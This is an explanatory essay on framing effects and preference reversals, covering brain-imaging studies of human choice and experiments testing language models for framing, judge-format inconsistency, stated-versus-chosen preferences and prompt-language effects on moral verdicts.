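In 2006, the neuroscientist Benedetto De Martino and co-authors scanned the brains of 20 students and graduates as they made choices about money. In each trial, participants were given a starting amount, such as £50, and chose between a sure option and a gamble. The sure option was worded as either "keep £20" or "lose £30", which both leave £20. The gamble appeared as the same pie chart under either wording. In this example, the chart would show a 40% chance of keeping the whole £50 and a 60% chance of losing it all, which is also worth £20 on average.

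Participants gambled on 42.9% of trials when the sure option was worded as "keep" and on 61.6% when it was worded as "lose". All 20 participants showed the effect to some degree, and 16 seemed unaware of it. This task avoids some of the weaknesses of the disease problem. Participants saw the starting amount, so they had little reason to read "keep £20" as "keep at least £20". The wording also changed from trial to trial, so they were unlikely to infer much from it about a speaker's opinion.

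The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. De Martino and co-authors compared activity across the four combinations of wording and choice:

(sure after "keep" + gamble after "lose") − (gamble after "keep" + sure after "lose")

Each wording and each type of choice appears once on each side of the minus sign, so a brain region's response to the word "lose", or to gambling, cancels out. This leaves the difference between choices that follow the frame and choices that go against it. The amygdala was more active when participants followed the frame, and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that often responds to conflict between possible actions, was more active when they went against it.

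De Martino and co-authors inferred that an emotional system involving the amygdala draws people towards sure gains and away from sure losses, and that a more analytical system sometimes opposes it. This interpretation is close to the idea of multiple internal drives, and researchers still repeat it, for example in *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* (2025).

Amygdala activity did not predict how susceptible each person was to the framing effect, although it might be expected to if the amygdala's response caused the effect. People who resisted the frame had more activity in the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The correlations at two points in this area were 0.8 and 0.75. These are probably overestimates, because the sample was small and the points were where the correlation peaked.

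### From an active region to a mental process

Neuroscientists use the term *reverse inference* for reasoning from activity in a brain region to the mental process behind it. Bayes' rule shows how much such an inference is worth. If E means that a task involves emotion and A means that the amygdala is active, then

P(E | A) = P(A | E) · P(E) / [P(A | E) · P(E) + P(A | not E) · P(not E)]

Suppose that half of all tasks involve emotion and that the amygdala is active in 60% of those. If it is active in only 10% of other tasks, activity raises the probability that a task involves emotion from 50% to 86%. If it is active in 40% of other tasks, the probability rises only to 60%.

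The amygdala also takes part in reward learning, so it might be more active simply because a participant values the option they are about to choose. Its activity would then reflect a preference produced elsewhere in the brain.

Activity in the anterior cingulate is equally ambiguous. A person who usually takes the sure gain probably gambles mostly when the two options seem almost equally good. Such close decisions are hard even for an agent with a single goal, so signs of conflict in this region do not show that reason is restraining an emotion.

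### Framing with little or no amygdala response

Roiser, de Martino and colleagues (2009), in *A Genetically Mediated Bias in Decision Making*, tested whether people with a more reactive amygdala are more susceptible to framing. They recruited 30 people who had two copies of either the short or the long version of a stretch of DNA that affects the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Earlier studies had linked the short version to stronger amygdala responses.

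The framing effect was larger in people with two short versions of the serotonin transporter gene than in people with two long versions, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). In the short-version group, the amygdala was also more active when people followed the frame than when they went against it. The long-version group showed no such difference, and Roiser and colleagues acknowledge that processes unrelated to emotion may have caused that group's smaller framing effect.

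When people with two long versions chose against the frame, activity in their amygdala and anterior cingulate was more closely linked. Roiser and colleagues suggest that the cingulate was restraining the amygdala, but their method cannot show which region influenced the other. Later genetic findings are mixed. *The Genetics of Risk Aversion* (2022) reports that most studies associate the short version with risk aversion and susceptibility to framing, but that one found the link with risk aversion only for gains.

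Studying people with amygdala damage provides a more direct test of whether the framing effect depends on the amygdala. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) gave the keep-or-lose task to 34-year-old twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of their brains. One twin gambled 15 percentage points more often under the loss wording than under the gain wording, and the other 18 points more often. The average difference among 20 healthy women was 23 points, and both twins were well within the normal range.

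The twins also seemed more willing to gamble overall. Talmi and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of healthy people would gamble less than the twins did, although the difference was not statistically significant. The twins favoured the gamble under both wordings, so the frame changed how often they gambled but did not reverse their preference.

The twins' results are good evidence that framing effects can occur without an amygdala, but they don't show that the amygdala plays no part in these effects in healthy people. The twins had probably lived with the damage since early in life, so other regions may have taken over its role. This is plausible because monkeys with amygdala damage from infancy behave differently from those damaged as adults. With only two patients, the experiment also couldn't rule out a moderate reduction in the effect. Talmi and colleagues did not measure skin conductance,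 a sign of emotional arousal, so the twins may still have had an emotional reaction to the wording.

The result also bears on whether the words "keep" and "lose" work like the cues in transfer experiments. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* (2010) found that cues previously paired with winning or losing could bias similar choices, and that this bias was associated with left amygdala activity. Amygdala damage disrupts transfer in rats, so if framing used the same mechanism, the twins should have shown little or no framing effect unless other regions had compensated.

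### A comparison with 8,000 other studies

If emotion causes people to follow a frame, their brain activity when they do so should resemble activity in studies of emotion. Li, Smith and colleagues tested this in *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion* (2017) by scanning 143 people, about seven times as many as in the 2006 experiment. Participants gambled on 37% of trials under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording. The effect was about the same whether they played for a charity or for themselves, which counts somewhat against the idea that it comes from fear of losing one's own money.

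Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the amygdala and anterior cingulate as before, but many other regions were more active when participants followed the frame. They compared the overall pattern of activity with 2,592 maps from Neurosynth, a database covering more than 8,000 imaging studies. Each map shows the activity associated with a term such as "fear" or "resting". This comparison is a better basis for reverse inference than relying on a single region, because it considers the whole brain and what activates each part in other studies.

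Li and colleagues found that brain activity during frame-following choices most resembled activity at rest, while activity during choices against the frame resembled that seen in demanding tasks. The correlation with the map for "fear" was only 0.14, and with the map for "pain" it was 0.02. On individual trials, the more a participant's brain activity resembled the resting maps, the more likely they were to follow the frame, whether that meant taking the sure gain or gambling to avoid the sure loss. Resemblance to the emotion maps did not predict their choices. Li and colleagues conclude that people follow frames when they put in less mental effort.

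However, the comparison gave the resting maps an advantage. Li and colleagues selected these maps because they were among the ten that best matched frame-following choices in the experiment, and used them to predict choices in the same data. They selected the emotion maps by their labels instead. A fairer test would choose both sets using one group of participants and predict the choices of another. The advantage may not explain the whole result, since they selected the maps of demanding tasks in a similar way and those maps did not predict individual choices.

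Li and colleagues also relied on reverse inference when they interpreted brain activity resembling that of the resting brain as a sign of low effort. The network active at rest is also active when people think about others, although the similar results for charity and personal gain make that explanation less likely. Participants took longer to choose against the frame than with it (1.92 seconds, compared with 1.75), which could mean more effort or just a closer decision. The sample excluded people who always gambled or always took the sure amount, so it provides little evidence about people whom the wording never affects.

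Even if the conclusion about effort is right, it doesn't explain why an inattentive person prefers to keep £20 but gambles rather than lose £30. The wording might direct their attention to a gain or a loss, or activate a drive that they would resist if they thought harder.

Electrical recordings from the scalp suggest that wording can change how people value a sure option before they can compare it with a gamble. Yu and Zhang (2014), in *Neural evidence for description dependent reward processing in the framing effect*, showed participants the sure option for a second before showing the gamble. When participants stood to win money, a signal associated with disappointing outcomes differed between the two wordings of the sure option within 200 to 300 milliseconds. When they stood to lose money, the signal did not differ, even though the wording still affected their choices, so the signal can't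 account for the whole framing effect. The experiments were small, with 18 and 14 participants.

### A parallel dispute about delayed rewards

Someone may prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow, but prefer $11 in a year and a day to $10 in a year. A common formula for this reversal gives an immediate reward its full value u, and a reward after a delay t the value

β · δᵗ · u

where δ is the usual discount for each period of waiting and β, which is below 1, is an extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate. In the earlier example of the two snacks, β was 0.5 and there was no other discount.

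In 2004, Samuel McClure and co-authors proposed that β and δ reflect separate brain systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The ventral striatum, parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays. When people chose a later payment over one available that day, these areas were more active than the first group. The team concluded that an impulsive system competes with a patient one.

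But an immediate payment is also worth more to the person choosing, so even a single valuation system should respond to it more strongly. In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007), Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher used people's choices to estimate how much each person valued delayed payments. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate followed these estimates, so the supposedly impulsive regions seem to respond to the value of delayed rewards too.

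This is evidence against two systems that each value a different kind of reward. It doesn't rule out multiple drives, because several drives could contribute to the total value that these regions track. That total is V in the drives formula, and a signal for V doesn't show how many terms went into it.

These studies also show how much the interpretation of a region's activity depends on the task. McClure placed the posterior cingulate in the impulsive system, Kable and Glimcher found that it tracked value, and Li and colleagues thought its activity suggested a resting brain. Medial prefrontal activity was associated with resisting frames in one experiment and with the temptation of immediate money in another, although the exact locations may differ.

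Beliefs could also explain the reversal. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* (2021) describes an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82% of people chose the earlier reward when it was immediate, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. Making both rewards uncertain greatly reduced this difference, which suggests that people had been treating the immediate reward as the only certain one. *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards* (2026) suggests that people may also be mistaken about how long the delay is.

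### Changing one side of a reversal

To show that a brain process causes a reversal, researchers have to change the process and see whether choices change. *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making* (2022) did this by passing a weak electric current through the scalp. Stimulation meant to excite this region produced a smaller framing effect than stimulation meant to inhibit it. But it also improved participants' assessment of the probability of losing, and these more accurate beliefs might explain the smaller framing effect.

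A related experiment, *Self-referencing versus other-referencing in gambling* (2025), again found that excitatory stimulation reduced the difference in brain activity between frames. That difference had a correlation of only 0.22 with how much the frame changed participants' ratings of pleasantness, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

Changing people's emotions comes closer to testing a particular drive. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* (2015) reports that these emotions changed risk-taking only under the gain wording. It also describes evidence that pleasant pictures reduced gambling under the loss wording and removed the framing effect. One would expect these one-sided changes if the drive explanation were right. But an emotion can also change how likely a loss seems, so researchers would need to measure participants' estimates of the odds.

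The invented figures below show why both sides of the reversal matter. They start from roughly the gambling rates in the 2006 experiment.

| What the intervention changes | Gambles after "keep" | Gambles after "lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 62% |
| General willingness to gamble | 58% | 77% |
| Overall influence of the wording | 50% | 54% |
| Dread of a sure loss | 43% | 45% |

Damage that makes people more willing to gamble, as it may have done in the twins, should raise both figures. Paying more attention to the amounts should lower the higher figure and raise the lower one. If dread of a sure loss causes the reversal, removing that dread should lower only the second figure. Participants' estimates of the money and the odds should stay the same, and they should still notice the word "lose", since missing it would also lower only the second figure.

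A supporter of prospect theory could reply that the intervention had only changed the part of the value function that deals with losses. The two explanations would then be similar, because much of the multiple-drives explanation is that researchers can alter the response to losses without affecting anything else. Such a precise change is difficult in a human brain because a current through the scalp affects many cells with different functions. It is easier to attempt in an artificial network, whose internal activity researchers can edit directly.

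## Framing and evaluation-format tests on language models

Researchers can ask a network to choose between options before they edit its internal activity. A language model is a network trained to predict text, and developers train most of these models further to follow instructions, so they can take many of the same tests as people. A model usually picks each word at random from the likely continuations, so it can give different answers to the same question. A setting called the temperature controls how random the picks are.

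Experimenters can ask a model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, each with no memory of the others. With people, they have to compare different groups or ask the same person twice and risk that the person remembers the first answer. But a model may have read about the disease problem, and the usual answers to it, during training. If it picks the certain option when the wording is "saved" and the gamble when the wording is "die", it may just be reproducing a familiar text, which would be more like a habit than a belief or a drive.

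### Ruling out noise

Random sampling, the order of the options and small details of phrasing can all make a model seem to reverse a preference. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how much this noise contributes in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. They described the odds either as, say, a 60% chance of success or as a 40% chance of not succeeding, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

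The answers to the two wordings differed in 32% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common difference was that a model answered "uncertain" under the success wording and "no" under the failure wording. The wording mostly affected whether a model gave definite advice.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and gave each version to three models three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7% of comparisons, while answers to different wordings disagreed in 34%. If noise caused all the disagreement, these rates would be about equal. The effect was about as large with the original sentences, so it did not depend on their exact phrasing.

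When the prompt stated both probabilities in a common format, disagreement between the two versions fell to 7%. The common format supplied the missing number but also removed much of the difference in wording, so either change could have reduced disagreement. Instructing the models to work out the other probability is a better test because it keeps the original wording. This reduced disagreement only to 23%, so either the models followed the instruction poorly or something besides the missing number affected their answers.

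The order of the options can matter as much as the wording. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged which of two texts was more relevant to a search. Swapping the texts changed the verdict for about 24% to over 45% of pairs, depending on the model. Experimenters usually alternate the order and average the results, which makes a model that always picks the first option appear indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) is named after this problem. Reporting the results for each order separately would reveal the bias.

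Paraphrases need checking too, because sentences that seem equivalent may make different claims. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) treats "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, but someone could accept one and reject the other without being inconsistent.

### Letting models read more about the options

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether extra information reduces the framing effect. The models made 11,519 choices about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each scenario, a safe option kept a third of what was at risk, and a risky option kept either everything or nothing. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and the options appeared in random order.

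Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of seven information cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Benefits" and "Worst case". The limit was zero, two, three or four cards. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option under gain wording and under loss wording. The gap between the two is in brackets, in percentage points, and was calculated before rounding.

| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
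|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% (62) | 100% / 89% (11) | 100% / 96% (4) |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% (41) | 99% / 84% (15) | 100% / 94% (6) |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% (69) | 98% / 97% (2) | 100% / 90% (10) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% (27) | 98% / 81% (17) | 98% / 92% (7) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% (79) | 99% / 55% (44) | 99% / 68% (32) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% (60) | 96% / 60% (36) | 100% / 34% (66) |

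Without cards, the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points, and four of the six models switched from mostly safe to mostly risky choices under loss wording. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still mostly chose the safe option.

The cards control for beliefs. Like many of Mandel's participants, a model might read "200 people are saved" as "at least 200". The "Worst case" card corrects this by stating that 400 people are not saved, and the "Benefits" card describes the same outcome in terms of people saved. If a mistaken belief about the number of survivors caused the gap, reading both cards should close the gap.

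All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none, but Chandramouli and Gernand point out two other possible reasons. The prompt format changed, because models with no cards answered immediately, while the others first chose which cards to open and answered in a second step. Most of the added details, such as delays and unknown side effects, also counted against the gamble.

Cards that favour the safe option can shrink the gap between gain and loss wording without making the model less sensitive to wording. Suppose a model picks the safe option 95% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording. If the cards add 3 to the safe option's advantage inside the logistic choice rule under both wordings, these rates rise to 99.7% and 93%. The gap falls from 55 points to 7 only because the rate under gain wording had almost no room to rise.

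This may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but the estimated effect of loss wording was about −2.1 on the logistic scale both with no cards and with four.

The prompt format was the same whether the limit was two cards or four. When the limit rose from two to four, the gap narrowed for four models but grew for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini. With a limit of four, GPT-4o-mini opened "Worst case" in 95% of runs and "Benefits" in 86%, so it opened both in at least 81%. Missing information about the outcomes therefore does not easily explain its 66-point gap. But the gap does not establish a drive, because the model may have been influenced more by the wording of the options than by the cards, or may have followed a pattern from its training data.

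For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained after they read cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, which closely resembles the textbook disease problem. Without the outbreak, their gaps were at most 3 points. The mention of deaths or familiarity with the textbook problem may explain this, but Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which. An unfamiliar scenario involving deaths would help to separate these explanations.

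When no cards were available, the gap also differed between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

A yoked design would test beliefs more directly, and it is easy to run on models because they start each conversation afresh. In one run, the model would read the gain or loss version and estimate how many people would survive under each option. In a second run, the same model would choose using those estimates and a neutral description.

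### Reasoning and conversational models

The six models answered without first working through the problem. Developers train *reasoning models*, often on mathematics, to work through problems before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models, some reasoning and some conversational. The leading reasoning models' choices closely matched those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. They report that framing outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected the conversational models but not the reasoning models.

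However, Ge and colleagues' loss versions changed the outcomes as well as the wording. In one problem, the gain version offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and the loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. An agent that maximises its expected payoff gambles in the first case, where the gamble is worth 4,000 on average, and accepts the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues count an agent as consistent if it switches like this. But an agent that dislikes risk may take the certain option both times, and it would then count as inconsistent despite having one stable goal.

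The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models calculate payoffs than of whether they resist a change of wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models, did respond to wording in Zhang and colleagues' main test, changing its recommendation in 33% of cases. It did so in 14% of cases in the smaller test with conversational prompts.

Reasoning and conversational models could still have the same goal and differ because reasoning models calculate better. Open models trained for mathematical reasoning followed expected payoffs more closely than versions of the same models trained for conversation. Conversational models also did worse when they had to work out the odds from a list of past payoffs, as expected if they calculate poorly. But mathematical training might also teach a model to treat these questions as exercises in maximising a payoff, which would change its goal as well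 as its skill.

On the multiple-drives reading, a model might, for example, have a tendency to prefer guaranteed gains and a competing tendency to pick the higher expected payoff, which reasoning strengthens. One result seems to support this. Conversational models often followed expected payoffs less closely when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a one-sentence explanation. If the models departed from expected payoffs only because they hadn't calculated them, asking for the mathematics should have helped. But the prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model might have written its answer before doing any mathematics.

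A fairer test would give a model the correct expected payoffs alongside two wordings of the same choice. That should eliminate calculation errors, but a drive that responds to the wording should still make the model's answers differ. As with Li and colleagues' low-effort explanation of human framing, showing that reasoning removes the effect would not explain why the wording had an effect.

### A choice that depends on what others do

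In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found one of the largest effects of wording. They asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person picks A or B. Those who pick A survive, and those who pick B die if fewer than half pick B. One version of the prompt described these risks to the individual. The other said that if most people pick A, those who picked B will die, and if most pick B, everyone will survive.

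Each model answered each version 20 times. The models picked B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% of responses to the second. The three Mistral models went from never picking B to always picking it, while the three DeepSeek models' rate rose only from 25% to 35%.

Noise can't explain a difference this large, but beliefs about other voters might. Suppose survival is worth 1 to the agent and helping to protect others is worth 0.3. Picking A is worth 1, and picking B is worth q + 0.3, where q is the chance that enough others pick B. The agent should pick A if q is 0.5 and B if q is 0.8. The second version may raise q by presenting B as the obvious way for everyone to survive. It also doesn't state that A is always safe, so a model that fails to work this out may wrongly believe that A is risky.

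An experimenter could remove both sources of error by stating in each version that A is safe and what share of people will pick B. If the models' answers still differed between versions, a drive to cooperate that is triggered by talk of collective survival would be more plausible.

In an exploratory analysis, the change was smaller among responses with visible reasoning. Models picked B in 0.3% of these responses in the first version and 25% in the second, compared with 5% and 81% of the rest. Reasoning may help a model identify A as safe, but the groups were unequal in size, and differences between the models in each group could explain part of the result.

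### Scoring answers alone and in pairs

Developers often use language models to judge answers written by other models. A judge can score one answer at a time or pick the better of two, and these formats closely parallel separate and joint evaluation.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that the scores Llama-3.1-70B gave answers on a five-point scale conflicted with its verdicts when comparing two answers in 23.3% of cases. Actual reversals must be rarer, because this figure includes pairs with equal scores but a clear winner, and pairs with different scores but a tied verdict. The comparison method also counted a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, so sensitivity to order added to the total.

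Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, helped reduce the conflicts to 14.9%. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from forcing different judgments into the same whole number.

Comparing two answers directly can reveal a difference that their scores don't show. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. In 3,662 pairs, both answers had the same score even though one was better by the reference standard. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. This fits the evaluability hypothesis.

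Comparison can also give weight to things that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a judge model had liked less and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The difference could arise because only comparison activates a pull towards assertive answers, or because comparison draws more attention to whatever distinguishes two similar answers. Sunstein's CD buyers made a similar mistake when they paid for a reduction in distortion they might not hear.

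*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found the same kind of difference in models that judge speech. For one model, adding silence to a recording left the score unchanged in about 85% of cases, but the recording with added silence won only 7% of direct comparisons.

Many disagreements between the formats may just reflect answers that are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, yet it still picked winners when comparing answers in pairs, and its picks often changed when it repeated the comparison. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly links inconsistency to how close the two answers are in quality. To count real reversals, researchers would need pairs on which a model gives stable but opposite verdicts in the two formats.

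In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The ratings for gains fit the form xᵖ, where x is the amount. When models rated one amount at a time, p was between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, p rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

If p is 0.2, winning £10 rates only 1.6 times as high as winning £1, but if p is 0.95, it rates 8.9 times as high. More money rates higher in both cases, but changing p could still reverse a choice between a certain amount and a gamble. With p at 0.2, a certain £4 rates higher than an even chance of £10, at 1.32 to 0.79. With p at 0.95, the even chance of £10 rates higher, at 4.5 to 3.7.

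Ratings also became more proportional when models gave them one at a time but could see their earlier ratings, so the list format was not the only cause. The models' choices mostly followed expected payoffs, and their ratings did not reliably improve predictions of those choices. But every choice involves a comparison, and Marks and Vollberg conclude the results do not show that feelings and choices depend on separate values.

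### Stated principles and choices in detailed scenarios

A model may endorse a general principle and then choose against it in a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025) asked models 23 general questions and followed each with choices in specific scenarios. On average, the probability of following a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues propose that small changes in context activate different principles, which is close to the multiple-drives interpretation.

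But several of their scenarios changed the facts. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and chose to steer a car into one person to avoid hitting five. It refused when steering would hit two people instead of one. An agent with a single goal could make all three judgments if it thought that saving five lives justified one death but not two.

In another case, GPT-4.1 answered that people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. It chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter, but the one who earned more when playing a woman called Kate. The first question was about people in general, while in the role-play the model may have been predicting what Kate would do, so a stereotyped belief about women could explain the switch. When asked for its reasons, the model cited compatibility and did not mention gender, so its explanation was a poor guide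 to the cause.

Forced choices can also make a model seem to have preferences that it lacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of their comparison. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of allowing 24 models to answer neutrally or abstain. When models had these options while stating their preferences, the remaining stated preferences matched their later forced choices much better. When they could also abstain from the choices, they abstained so often that the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to around zero or below.

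Mahajan and colleagues also added each model's stated preferences to its instructions before it chose, but this did not reliably make the choices match the preferences. A reminder should help a model that has one ranking and loses track of it in a detailed scenario. The remaining mismatch is compatible with competing drives, but the models may also have had no definite ranking.

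## Prompt language and cultural cues in language models

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a language model's responses to a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when the story was in English but sided with them when it was in Chinese.

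On the multiple-drives reading, the Chinese text activated different values in the model, such as loyalty to family. On the single-goal reading, the model always tries to give a verdict that suits the asker's surroundings, and it took the Chinese text as a sign that the asker lives in China. The chance that it condemns the parents is then

P(condemn | language) = Σₛ P(condemn | s) · P(s | language)

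where s is a possible background of the asker. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, use a similar formula to describe how a helpful model should adapt to its user.

Suppose the model would condemn the parents 70% of the time for an American asker and 30% of the time for a Chinese one. If it is 90% sure that a prompt in English comes from an American and a prompt in Chinese comes from a Chinese person, it will condemn them 66% of the time in English and 34% in Chinese. But if the asker says they live in China, the figure should be 30% in both languages. If Chinese text activates different values directly, a gap between the languages should remain. A gap could also remain because the model understands one language less well.

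### Moral judgments in many languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave 19 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They translated 460 scenarios into 107 languages, and every model's preferences varied with the language. In most languages, for example, Llama 3.1 70B always saved people over pets, but it saved pets more often in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino.

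This model gave similar answers in English, Finnish and Chinese, and another set of similar answers in German, Italian and Ukrainian. The languages within each group do not seem to share a culture. A model that used language to infer local norms would probably treat English more like German than like Chinese.

Some of the variation must be noise. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the dilemmas for two Llama models in 14 languages, two paraphrases in the same language produced the same answer about 81% of the time.

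If a model treats the prompt's language as a cue to local norms, its answers in each language should match the opinions of that language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the majority of those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a separate set of dilemmas from China, the models agreed with Chinese annotators slightly more when answering in Russian than in Chinese.

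Farid and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the moral values the native speakers reported in a questionnaire. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these values significantly predicted the models' choices. The models' reasoning varied less than their verdicts. Qwen-3.5-27B, the best performer, mostly weighed consequences in five languages and relied more on duties only in Hindi.

These results make it unlikely that changing the prompt language simply switches a model to the values of the people who speak that language. They are weaker evidence against the single-goal reading, because a model may aim to follow local norms but misjudge them. Poor comprehension could also explain the low scores in Hindi and Arabic.

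### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

When someone asks a question in Chinese, the model usually reasons in Chinese too. Li and colleagues varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. They used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have acted wrongly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged each story in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. The table shows how often one of them, Ernie, judged that the poster of a Reddit story had acted wrongly.

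| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test would compare only 54.9% with 30.9%, which does not show where the difference comes from. With all four figures, the effect of each language is the average change when the other stays the same:

Story language: (|57.4 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 33.7|) / 2 = 2.65 points

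Reasoning language: (|33.7 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 57.4|) / 2 = 23.85 points

Li and colleagues report average effects across the nine models of 7.16 points for reasoning language and 3.46 for story language on the Reddit stories, and 6.88 and 3.34 on the Chinese ones. The rates they list for each model instead give averages of 11.3 and 7.2 on the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures, but the reported ratio of about two to one is uncertain.

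These figures measure changes in overall severity. Changing the story's language and changing the reasoning language each reversed roughly 18% of individual verdicts on the Reddit stories. The reversals caused by story language mostly cancelled out, whereas Chinese reasoning tended to make verdicts more lenient.

The language of a story is a good clue to where its author lives, so a model that adapts to the author should respond to that language. The language of reasoning had a larger effect than the language of the story, which seems to favour the multiple-drives reading. But the instruction to reason in Chinese began, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." A model could take this as a request for a Chinese person's opinion.

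Ernie's results suggest that the instruction to reason in English changed its verdicts without changing the language of its reasoning. When Li and colleagues gave it the Chinese collection in Chinese with this instruction, it reasoned in English 0% of the time. Yet it condemned 44% of the authors, compared with 32% when told to reason in Chinese. It may still have written its final explanations in English.

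Some of the models' explanations mention China. In one story, a website moderator deletes controversial discussions. The English verdict condemned this as censorship, while the Chinese verdict excused it on the grounds that social media management in China emphasizes "a clean cyberspace". The difference suggests a changed belief about where the moderator works, but Li and colleagues chose this example because the verdict had reversed, and a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its answer.

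If Chinese activated loyalty to family, that value should gain weight relative to others. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly several moral considerations predicted each model's verdicts, and found that the ranking of these considerations hardly changed between conditions (average correlation 0.88). The models mainly changed in how severe they were overall. One possible reason is that they reasoned less in Chinese. Shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts, and their Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters, though Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same thing.

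### People judging in a foreign language

People, too, sometimes become more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) discusses this in terms of two processes, an emotional intuition that protects individual rights and a more deliberate weighing of outcomes. If a foreign language weakens the intuition, this account is close to the multiple-drives reading.

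Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found evidence against the emotional part of this explanation. A foreign language made people more willing to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but not to divert the trolley towards one person. It dulled their emotions in both cases, but this did not account for the change in judgment. Geipel and colleagues suggest instead that social and moral norms come to mind less easily in a foreign language. That would be an effect on knowledge or attention, which is compatible with having a single goal.

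The effect in people is also small. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found a very small effect, and only when the action involves direct contact with the victim. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect in 52 students who had been highly proficient in both Catalan and Spanish from an early age, though a sample this size could miss a small effect. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, conclude that proficiency and comprehension matter. Together, these findings suggest that the effect comes from using a language people know less well, whatever culture it belongs to.

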